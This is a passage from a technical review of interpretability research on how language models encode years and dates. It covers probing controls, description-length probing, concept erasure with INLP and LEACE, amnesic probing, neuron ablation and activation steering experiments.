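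Gurnee and Tegmark describe no robustness check that uses shuffled dates, an untrained network or the words alone. The lack of a shuffled-date control hardly matters, for the reasons above. The other two controls would have been more useful, especially for the headlines.

Their test of leaving a year out of the probe's training data partly rules out the possibility that the probe relies on words tied to particular dates. Without headlines from 2020, the probe cannot learn that "Socially Distanced" points to that year. Leaving out a year raised the error for headlines only slightly, so words peculiar to a single year can't explain most of the score. Words that are common for several years in a row, such as a president's name, could still help the probe date headlines from the missing year.

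Barenholtz later compared Llama-2-7B's activations for historical figures with static word vectors averaged over each name, and the vectors predicted dates much less well. These vectors are a stricter baseline than the words alone because they are trained on large amounts of text and so contain some historical information. The activations' better predictions are therefore good evidence that the model adds information beyond the separate words of a name.

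### What counts as information?

All these controls depend on a distinction between what the activations contain and what the probe learns. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject that distinction in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and labels. Apart from sampling error, a probe can only underestimate this quantity, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complicated it is. On this view, researchers have no reason to prefer simple probes or penalise memorisation. Maximising selectivity means choosing a probe that is bad at memorising, but they note that memorisation is part of knowing a language.

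Their argument raises a problem for probing in general, because it implies that the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. It also loses none if no two sentences give exactly the same activations, which is nearly certain with real-valued vectors, because the sentence could then in principle be recovered from its activations. The same holds for an untrained network that gives each sentence distinct activations.

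If a name belongs to only one person, it determines that person's year of death. Even an untrained network's activation for "Cleopatra" therefore contains the full year of her death, as long as no other name produces the same activation. But to extract the year, the probe itself would have to contain the fact of when she died.

Pimentel and colleagues suggest measuring how much an activation adds to a simpler baseline. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty about a tag is 3.61 bits. A static vector of the word reduces it to 0.39 bits and BERT's activation to 0.23, so the gain from BERT is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages and zero or negative in the others. The true gain can't be negative, because one can in principle recover the word from BERT's activation, so where the measured gain was negative, the probes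 must have failed to extract information that was there.

This failure helps show what is wrong with mutual information as a measure of what a model has learned. The measure ignores how hard the information is to extract, and that difficulty affects later layers as much as it affects a probe. Pimentel and colleagues recognise this and recommend that researchers develop a rigorous measure of "ease of extraction", but they don't offer one.

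### Description length

A good candidate had appeared a month earlier. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. If they share a probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct label, Alice can send that label in −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident and correct probe makes the message short. But Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, so the total must include the bits needed to provide it.

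One method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to sufficient precision. The other, the online code, sends no weights. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without using a probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on that batch, with the same random seed, and Alice uses it to encode the next batch while Bob uses it to decode. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until Alice has sent them all. If the probe learns quickly, the later batches take fewer bits to send.

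For example, take 1,000 songs from seven decades. Without a probe, encoding each song's decade takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits, or 2,807 bits in all. Suppose that with one model's activations, the probe does no better than chance for the first 100 songs, then gives the correct decade a probability of 90%. Each of the other 900 songs takes 0.15 bits, so the total is about 418 bits. If the probe needs 800 songs to improve in the same way with another model's activations, the total is about 2,276 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the first needs less than a fifth as many bits.

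Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a nonlinear probe. The lengths here are for the online code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

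Before the first layer, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needs far more bits to encode the random tags. Across ten sizes and shapes of probe, ranking the two sets of tags by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight cases at this layer. Ranking them by description length, the number of bits needed, gave the right order in all ten.

Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a related experiment on part-of-speech tags, the probe was 97.8% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% accurate on a version with random layers, while the online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long. But when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network than for ELMo's second layer.

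This answers the puzzle about Cleopatra. An untrained network may contain every year of death in principle, but learning some of the years helps a probe predict others only where names share words, so Alice would have to spell out most of the dates. If a trained model arranges people roughly by date along a direction, a probe can learn that direction from a modest number of examples, and Alice then has to send much less information about the remaining dates. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes with fewer weights address a similar question less directly, by showing how the score rises as the probe gets larger.

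A short code still doesn't show that the model learned anything. The simplified untrained network, with its twenty tokens for years, would also give a short code because the probe needs only twenty values. Description length is most useful for comparing a trained model with an untrained one, in place of accuracy or R².

### Encoded but not needed

Suppose a probe for the year does better than the same probe on an untrained network or on the words alone, works on periods missing from its training data, and gives a short code. We could then be fairly confident that the model's training produced activations from which the year is easy to read. We still wouldn't know whether the model uses the year.

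Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this gap by controlling what a model needs to learn. They trained models to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset for this task, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs whose main verbs are both in the past tense. Because tense is the same in every example, it cannot help a model choose the right answer. They trained some models on these pairs and others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

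They then trained probes to tell past from present tense on a separate set of sentences, where guessing gives 50%. For one type of model, the probe reached 82.8% when the model had past-tense training and 82.9% when it had mixed training. Across the four types they tried, the largest difference was about two percentage points. Results were similar for probes trained to tell whether the subject or the object of a sentence is singular or plural. The probes can't have reached these scores by memorising words, because the words that carry the label in the test set don't occur in the probe's training set.

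Much of the information came from the word vectors that the models started with, which other researchers had trained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense for the same type of model fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. They report that models encode these properties to some extent even when the task doesn't require them and the word vectors start out random. In artificial tasks, models even encoded a property that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

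The experiment by Ravichander and colleagues shows that a model can encode a property its task doesn't require, but not that the property has no effect on the output. Training a model only on past-tense sentences doesn't teach it to make its answers depend on tense, but those answers might still change if it were given a sentence in the present tense.

A language model may likewise encode a date that a particular answer doesn't need. A song's release date helps to predict the next word in some of the model's training text, so the date may be easy to read whenever the song's title appears, even in a prompt about who wrote it. The controls in this section can't detect whether the answer depends on the date, because they only compare probe scores without changing the model's computation.

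## Removing the year

Removing the year from a model's activations should change its answers if and only if the model uses the year. To test this, a researcher finds the directions from which a probe can predict the year, removes them from the activations while the model runs, and compares the output with and without the removal. It is hard to remove all the information about the year without also removing other information.

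### Projecting out a direction

Suppose a linear probe predicts the year as *w·h + b*. The part of the activation *h* that lies along *w* is *(w·h)w/‖w‖²*, and subtracting it gives

*h′ = h − (w·h)w / ‖w‖²*

Now *w·h′* is zero, so the probe predicts *b* for every input. The operation is called nullspace projection, because the nullspace of *w* is the set of activations that *w* maps to zero.

In the toy model from the first section, *h = (t, f)*, where *t* is the year on a continuous scale, *f* switches from −1 to +1 in 2024, and the output is 3*f*. A least-squares probe fitted to the years 1950 to 2050 uses only *t*, so projecting out its direction sets *t* to zero. The activation for 1990 goes from (−0.1, −1) to (0, −1), and the output stays at −3. A new probe can still predict the year from *f*, with an R² of 0.59, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the unchanged output that the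 model doesn't use the year. Projecting out that second direction too leaves (0, 0), and the output no longer favors "was" or "is" for any year.

Zero can also stand for a particular date. In the toy model, *t* = 0 is the value for the year 2000, so a model that used *t* would treat every year as 2000 after the projection, and its answers about 2000 wouldn't change.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) turned the repeated version into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats this on what is left until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common label. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on static word vectors, removing the difference between words associated with men and with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%,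 but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They worked with categories, but they note that the method extends easily to linear regression, which is needed to remove a year.

### LEACE

INLP can take dozens of rounds, and each round removes more of the activation. In *LEACE* (2023), researchers from EleutherAI and several universities derived a formula that does the job in one step. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the labels. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations, among all edits that apply a matrix and add a constant:

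*r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)*

Here *μ* is the average activation, and *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions without correlations. *P* projects onto the directions that covary with the labels after this rescaling, and *W⁺* undoes the rescaling. The method also works for numerical labels such as years, provided that the probe's error is measured by squared distance. For a single year label, the formula simplifies to

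*r(h) = h − (ŷ − ȳ) c / Var(ŷ)*

where *ŷ* is the year predicted by a least-squares probe, *ȳ* is the average year, and *c* lists the covariance of each entry of the activation with the year. In effect, LEACE works out how much each entry usually changes per predicted year and subtracts that amount.

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that a simpler steering method for erasing yes-or-no properties matches LEACE when the activations have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so the choice of method matters.

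LEACE guarantees only that linear probes fail. Applied to the toy model, it sets *t* to zero and replaces *f* with *f* − 0.0233(year − 2000). The result has no linear relation to the year over the whole century, but it still jumps by almost 2 between 2023 and 2024. The model's output therefore still has the correct sign for 85 of the 101 years, from 1958 to 2042, even though the model depends completely on the year. If the researcher also uses LEACE to erase the label "2024 or later" at the same time, the jump disappears and the model answers "was" for every year. The labels therefore have to include whatever distinction the model might be using, and the calendar year alone may not be enough.

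### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed each property from the activations after the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the version below, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and with nothing removed BERT was right about 94% of the time.

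Any large change to the activations might make BERT worse, so the researchers repeated the test, this time removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. In another control, they supplied the correct labels for the removed property as extra inputs and retrained only the part that predicts words. If BERT was missing only that property, this should restore its accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal | With labels restored |
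|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

The results for phrases are the clearest evidence against relying on probe scores. A probe correctly classified whether a word starts a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers and no longer need it at the end.

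They also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with the effect of removal (*p* = 0.871), and the rank correlation for the six properties is indeed about −0.09. This broader finding is fragile because the raw accuracies aren't comparable. Always guessing the most common label gives 86% for named entities and only 11% for grammatical relations. If we instead rank the properties by how far the probe beats that guess, the correlation with the loss of accuracy is about 0.77. But properties with more labels also had more directions removed, which could produce such a correlation by itself, and six properties are too few to settle whether probe accuracy is related to the effect of removal.

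### Damage that looks like use

BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties with gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, namely the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. An earlier paper, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), had found that a single such projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the similarities between words less. The figures below are the percentages of words that BERT predicted correctly, with the result for random directions in brackets:

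| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.6 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that the model uses the property. The other methods passed this control every time. They also give a much smaller estimate of how much BERT relies on grammatical relations. Removing these relations causes a loss of about 7 points with LEACE and 85 with INLP.

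The choice of method can even change which layer shows the largest effect. When the LEACE researchers erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time, the effect was largest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17.

Removing random directions is a weak control for removing the year, though. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions carries on average 1/4,096 of the variance, while Gurnee and Tegmark found the order of events among the dozen or so directions that carry the most. Removing a high-variance direction is likely to do more damage whatever it represents. A fairer comparison would remove directions that carry as much variance but are unrelated to dates.

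Comparing with random directions doesn't rule out the effect of features correlated with the year. A direction that predicts when people died may also help the model recall their occupations, since monks are more common among medieval figures than modern ones. If removing the direction makes the model worse at questions about occupations, the comparison won't explain why. Restoring the correct labels addresses this problem more directly. When Elazar and colleagues restored the grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.78%, so INLP must have removed something else. For dates, the researcher would restore only the true year and check whether the answers recover. Asking the edited model questions unrelated to time also helps.

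### Copies that hide use

Removal can also fail to change the output because the model has another copy of the year. The copy may be in the same activation, in a form that a linear probe can't read, which is how the neural network could still recover gender after INLP. It may also be at other tokens. If a researcher erases 1960 only at the last word of "In 1960 there", attention in the next layer can copy it back from the tokens "196" and "0".

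Elazar and colleagues saw this kind of recovery in BERT. After they removed coarse parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found redundancy in how four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters use written years. Their prompts have the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right team depends on the year. The year can reach the last token directly or through the player's name, and the researchers could block either path by preventing attention to the year. They measured the model's score for the right team minus its score for the right team in a different year. Among prompts where at least one path alone improved this margin, each path improved it on its own in 73% to 82% of cases. Blocking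 one path may therefore leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses that path.

The margin is more informative than the answer. The contributions of the two paths roughly add up, so blocking one usually lowers the margin even if the right team still comes first. But if a model used its second copy only when the first was missing, blocking the first would change neither the answer nor the margin.

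To check for remaining copies of the year, a researcher can train new probes after the removal, including nonlinear ones, at later layers and at other tokens. If any probe still recovers the year, an unchanged answer is little evidence about whether the model uses it. The LEACE researchers erase a property at every layer. They fit each eraser to activations changed by the earlier erasers, because otherwise the later ones might miss some of the information. Erasing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B this way raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, which the researchers attribute to collateral damage.

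### Two time neurons in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark removed single neurons instead of directions. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers in the part of a layer that transforms each token separately. They chose two neurons in Llama-2-7b that track dates, L18.9387 and L19.3610 (the number before the dot is the layer), and set one at a time to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they list the ten places where the loss rose most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

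For L18.9387, the largest increase in loss was 2.254, at the start of an album title after "was released in June 1993 as the fourth single from the album". If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the correct token became about 9.5 times less likely. For L19.3610, the largest increase was 1.082, at the exclamation mark in the album title "Louder!". Of the 20 tokens on the two lists, 16 are in titles, mostly of songs and albums, and two are in people's names. Only two are digits of years, both for L19.3610, with increases of 0.912 and 0.866.

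The model might still use the neurons for dates. Seven of the ten passages for L18.9387 mention a year from 1991 to 1993, and knowing the date would help a model name the album a singer was promoting in 1992. But the neuron could just as well help with album titles in general. One way to tell would be to set the neuron to zero and see which titles become more likely. If they are albums by the same singer from other years, the neuron probably supplies the date. Gurnee and Tegmark report only the loss for the correct title.

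Gurnee and Tegmark also don't report the average loss or the effect of setting randomly chosen neurons to zero. Almost any neuron might matter a good deal for ten of the many tokens in a large set of articles. For example, L20.7423 tracks places, but two of the ten largest increases in loss from setting it to zero are for digits of years. These increases, 1.631 and 1.072, are larger than any for digits of years on the time neurons' lists. The ablations show that the two time neurons affect some predictions, but they give little evidence that the neurons do so by representing time. Gurnee and Tegmark also pinned L19.3610 at a range of values, which tests the effect of shifting the date rather than removing it.

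### Experiments on years in 2025 and 2026

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 turned up no experiment that erases a year with nullspace projection or LEACE and measures the effect on a model's answers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a method meant to remove information that these linear methods miss, but tests it on gender and race.

Other studies remove parts of the model that seem to deal with time. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) sets the output of selected attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer) to zero, and van Adrichem and colleagues disable parts of layers to find where a model works out the tense. The answer doesn't necessarily depend on a head that responds to the year. Niwa and colleagues picked out heads whose attention to the subject's name was especially sensitive to the year. Removing what these heads carried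 from the name to the last token changed the model's first choice in 2% to 5% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for randomly chosen heads with contributions of similar size.

Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) ran the experiment closest to removing a year, in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*. A transcoder imitates the part of a layer that works on each token separately, using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they found 31 features that were active at the year in all their prompts, whichever year it was. They then replaced each feature's activation *n* with −2(*n* + 1), which reverses the feature instead of removing it.

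Before this change, the model preferred the answer for the year in the question to the answer it would give if asked about the most recent case, by 0.052 in probability for questions about 2020. Afterwards it preferred the answer for the most recent case by 0.035. Reversing 31 arbitrary features instead left the original preference almost unchanged, at 0.048. This is decent evidence that the features help the model take account of a year in the question. But all 31 are active for every year, so they may mainly indicate that the question contains a year, and other features may represent which year it is.

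The intervention also lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 0.908 to 0.381. Intervening on arbitrary features was enough to lower it to 0.736. Govindan and colleagues found that probability had moved to answers that were correct for neither 2020 nor the most recent case. On arithmetic and common-sense questions, reversing the corresponding features had no effect in Gemma 2 2B or LLaMA 3.2 1B, but it had a large effect in Qwen3-4b, so at least in that model, the features affect more than dates.

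## Shifting the year along a direction

Removing the year can show that a model needs something in its activations, but not that this something is a date. A more direct test is to move the year from one value to another and see whether the answer follows. Researchers usually do this by steering. While the model runs, they replace the activation *h* with

*h + αv*

where *v* is a fixed vector and the strength *α* sets how far to push. If *v* points toward later years, a negative *α* should give earlier ones.

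If the model uses the date that *v* represents, a shift along *v* should do more than change the answer. It should move the answer to the intended year, and a larger shift should move it proportionally further. The model should otherwise write normal text, and adding a random vector of the same length should have much less effect.

The toy model from the first section shows why the intended year matters. Its output depends only on the switch *f*, which is −1 before 2024. Steering along the best linear probe changes only the continuous year *t*, so it has no effect. Suppose the researcher instead shifts both numbers by their average change per year, which is 0.01 for *t* and about 0.0233 for *f*. Starting from any past year, *f* becomes positive once the shift reaches 43 years. A researcher who checked only whether the verb could be flipped would call this a success, but the verb can be wrong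 for the intended year. Moving 1950 forward by 43 years gives "is", although 1993 is in the past, and moving 2020 forward by 10 years leaves "was", although 2030 is in the future.

Random vectors are needed as a comparison because any push can change an answer that was nearly a tie. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a projection of about 1/64 onto any given direction, so it should hardly move the year, but it can still disturb the model in other ways. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models toward "unknown" on trivia questions that a model had answered wrongly but got right in at least one of five further attempts. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers, while random vectors with the same side effect on unrelated text corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Without that comparison, the 11% might have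 been taken as evidence that steering retrieves facts.

### Pinning one neuron

Gurnee and Tegmark set the time neuron L19.3610 to zero and also pinned it, or held it fixed, at a range of other values. Pinning a neuron is a form of steering. A neuron adds its value times a fixed output vector *v* to the residual stream, so pinning it at *a′* instead of its usual value *a* adds an extra *(a′ − a)v*.

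The neuron's values have a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2-7b the title and creator of a work followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would be the digit for the decade. They used one famous song, one film and one book, fixed the neuron's value at every token, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Changing this neuron alone changed the model's prediction in all three cases.

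As a comparison, they pinned nine other neurons in the same layer, L19.0 to L19.8, which helps rule out the possibility that pinning any neuron at all changes the decade. However, they did not match these neurons to L19.3610 by output vector length or range of usual values, and pinning a neuron with a short output vector will have little effect whatever the neuron represents.

It is also unclear where the neuron acts. Because it was pinned at every token, it could change the date that the model associates with the title, or it could raise the probability of a particular digit at the final "19". In the second case, the neuron would affect which decade the model writes but no other answer that depends on the date. Pinning it only at the title's tokens would separate these possibilities, as would asking the model which of two works came first. Three works is also a very small sample, but the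 experiment does shift a date rather than just removing one, and the output changes accordingly.

### Birth years and other numbers

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) steered on a larger scale. They asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and saved the activation at the last token of the name. They did the same for years of death, populations, elevations, latitudes and longitudes, with 1,000 well-known people or places for each property.

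The researchers found directions with partial least squares, a regression method that looks for directions along which activations vary together with the labels. They used the model's own answers as labels instead of the true values. This suits a test of whether the model uses the encoded dates, because if the model has a wrong birth year for someone, its activations should help produce that wrong year. With seven of a possible 5,120 directions, the regression predicted the model's answers about birth years with an R² of 0.91.

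They then steered along one direction at a time, for 100 people or places that they had not used in the regression. They applied the change in five neighbouring layers, centred 30% of the way through the model, and at up to four tokens around the end of the name. The wide window was meant to stop later layers from undoing the change. They took the range of strengths from the training data and divided it into 80 steps. The table gives some of the model's answers for Popper, who was born in 1902, with the strengths rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

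| Strength | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1902 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1930 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The last row gives the Spearman rank correlation between strength and answer, which is 1 if every increase in strength gives a later year. Direction 5 comes close to 1, but its shifts are far from proportional to strength. The first step down moves Popper's birth 20 years earlier, and the next nine steps move it only another two. Direction 2 can move his birth later but never earlier. Direction 1 has a correlation of 0.91, even though it moves his birth to 1619 at half strength and back to 1815 at full strength.

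A high rank correlation therefore meets only part of the standard for a successful test. It shows that the answers move in the right direction, but Heinzerling and Inui did not choose a target year and check whether the model reached it. The measure also ignores the size of the changes, so a vector that moved every answer by only a year or two could score well. A comparison with random vectors of equal length would help for this reason, but the paper's main steering results don't include one. Its controls with shuffled labels and random activations apply only to the regression.

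Averaged over the 100 test cases, the rank correlation was 0.84 for birth years and 0.90 for the year a person started work. The results for other properties show that a regression score is a poor guide to how well steering works. Elevation was by far the hardest property to predict, with an R² of 0.43, but steering it gave a correlation of 0.88. Longitude had an R² of at least 0.79 but a steering correlation of only 0.55, although it is an awkward case because it jumps from 180° to −180°.

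Heinzerling and Inui also checked whether a direction for one property changes answers about others. Steering along the direction for birth years changed answers about years of death, with a correlation of 0.68. That is partly as it should be, since someone born in 1968 cannot have died in 1950. But such effects were common across all the properties. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property that the researchers meant to change and 0.53 for the others. In the 13B model, the averages were 0.85 and 0.58. (The first of these is hard to reconcile with the paper's own values of 0.55 for longitude and 0.65 for population, so the comparison is rough.)

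Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a shared set of directions for small and large numbers, which it turns into a year or a population depending on the question. Such a direction would pass every test in the table above. If pushing along a "birth year" direction also raises the model's answers about mountain heights and city sizes, the direction represents something broader than a date, even though the model uses it to answer questions about dates. Any test of steering for years should therefore include questions about numbers unrelated to the year.

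### Moving a work to a chosen year

Modell set specific years as targets, using the probe described earlier, called the manifold probe. Once it has found the smooth functions of the year that the activations can predict, *f₁*, *f₂* and so on, it runs the regression in the opposite direction. For each function it finds the vector *u* that best predicts the activations from the function's value. The estimated contribution of the year *z* to an activation is then

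*φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + u₃f₃(z)*

As *z* runs from 1950 to 2020, *φ(z)* traces a curve in activation space. Each point on the curve is the steering vector for one target year, whereas Heinzerling and Inui used different multiples of a single vector.

Modell fitted a separate curve for each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7b. He then selected 1,400 songs, films and books that the probe had not trained on, 200 from each decade. For each work, he gave the model a prompt about its release date and added 100 times *φ(z)* to the activation at the last token of the title, in one layer at a time. Testing 70 target years in each layer took 2,240 interventions per work, or more than three million in all. Modell measured success by the probability that the model would complete the prompt with a year within two years of the target.

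These results have two controls. One is a run of each prompt without steering. The other is the total probability that the model gives to the years from 1945 to 2025, which would fall if steering broke the text. This total changed very little, except when the targets were in the 1950s. There is no comparison with random vectors.

That gap matters less here than it does for rank correlations, because the measure of success requires a particular year. Any year the model might give is within two years of at most five of the 70 targets. An intervention that has the same effect whatever the target can therefore average at most 5/70, or about 7%, over all targets, whether it leaves the answer alone, makes the model guess at random or makes it answer 1999 every time. Random vectors unrelated to their targets would also average at most about 7%. Modell's averages for works from each decade rise above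 the unsteered runs in the earlier layers, which general damage can't easily explain. The same argument doesn't apply to results for a single target decade, because an intervention that always gave 1999 would do well on targets in the 1990s.

Modell reports only "some success" at moving the model to a given year. Some decades are also much easier to reach than others.

Under the paper's definitions, *φ(z)* is already the amount that the year *z* contributes to an activation, so a strength of 1 would be the natural choice. However, adding *φ(2005)* to a song from 1965 doesn't remove the activation's existing information about 1965. If the years lay along a straight line centred on 1985, the two contributions would cancel and give 1985. A large strength overwhelms the original year, but if the fitted vectors have the scale that the definitions imply, it also pushes the activation much further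 than any real work would. Activations outside the normal range can produce misleading effects, which a later section discusses. Subtracting the estimated contribution of the old year before adding the new one would avoid this problem and make it easier to tell whether the answer moves in proportion.

The curve may also represent more than the date. The method assumes that a work's year is independent of its other properties, but songs, films and books have different average dates in this dataset, and musical styles change over time. If many of the works from one decade are disco songs, the vector for that decade will also push a work toward disco. The model might then give a year in the 1970s because the song now resembles disco, without using a separate representation of the year. Asking the steered model for a work's genre, or whether it is a song or a film, would show whether steering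 changes those answers too.

### Readable but out of use

The most informative result of Modell's experiment is that the success of steering depends on the layer. Steering works best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade in which the work came out. Its success drops sharply after layer 15, and from layer 20 on it works no better than not steering. But probe scores level off after the first half of the layers, so a probe can read the release date from layer 25 about as well as from layer 15.

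In the later layers, the date is easy to read at the last token of the title, but changing it there has no effect on the answer. Modell doesn't explain the drop, but attention has probably already copied the date to later tokens. If most of the information about the work has reached the end of the prompt by about layer 15, a change to the title's activation in layer 20 comes too late. The old information can still remain in the residual stream at the title, so the probe can read the date there even after the model has used it.

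Gurnee and Tegmark's pinned neuron fits this explanation. It is in layer 19, where steering the title's last token has almost no effect, but they pinned it at every token, so it could still change the answer by acting at the tokens after the title. This is only indirect support, since the neuron might simply make certain digits more likely. Two interventions would provide a stronger test. If the explanation is right, adding Modell's vectors at the last token of the prompt in layer 20 should shift the year, and blocking attention from the later tokens to the title after layer 15 should change very little. Trying several steering strengths would also help, because 100 may suit some layers better than others.

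This affects how researchers should choose where to intervene. Someone who picked the layer with the best probe score could easily end up in the second half of the model. Steering the title there would have no effect, but that wouldn't show that the model doesn't use the date. Similarly, if a monitor read the date from those layers and something changed the date after the model had copied it, the monitor's reading could fail to match the model's answer.

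### Steering toward a period

A date can affect the style of a text as well as its facts. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered four models toward historical periods of English and Chinese. The English periods were Old (450–1150), Middle (1150–1500) and Early Modern (1500–1700), with everything since 1700 counted as Modern. The method can therefore move a text by centuries but isn't designed to move it from 1990 to 2010.

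They instructed a model to write as if it belonged to a given period, had it respond to 15 tasks such as describing a spring morning, and averaged its activations. They then subtracted the average for the same tasks in the modern period to get a steering vector. In a second version, they mixed in averages from real historical texts and drew a smooth curve through the vectors for all the periods. The vector they added was usually 5% to 15% as long as the activation. When they steered Qwen2.5-14B toward Early Modern English and asked how to live a good life, its answer began with "Thou shalt know thyselfe first".

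To test for more than style, An and colleagues asked for lists of things such as philosophers, inventions and tools. They measured leakage, the share of named items that come from after the target period, and precision, the share that don't. These are averages over the three historical periods:

| Model | Leakage, simple vectors | Leakage, curve | Precision, simple vectors | Precision, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
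| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.338 | 0.260 | 0.362 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruct | 0.370 | 0.356 | 0.613 | 0.644 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.597 | 0.530 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 0.260 | 0.449 | 0.740 | 0.518 |

The paper argues that models represent history as a continuous curve, and the curve clearly helps in the base model. In Llama and Gemma, however, the simple vectors do better on both measures. The standard deviations are also large, from 0.20 to 0.39. Leakage and precision should add up to 1 by definition, as they do for Gemma, but for the base model with simple vectors they add up to only 0.70, presumably because some responses contained nothing that could be dated. Part of the curve's advantage in precision may therefore come from getting the model to name more items.

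It is unclear how far these vectors represent time. A model writing in Old English will mention few modern inventions, whatever period it represents as the present, because Old English has no words for them. When An and colleagues added the Old English vector while a model read a Chinese prompt, the model answered in Old English. The vector changed the language of the response as well as its period, so its effects can't be attributed to the change in period alone.

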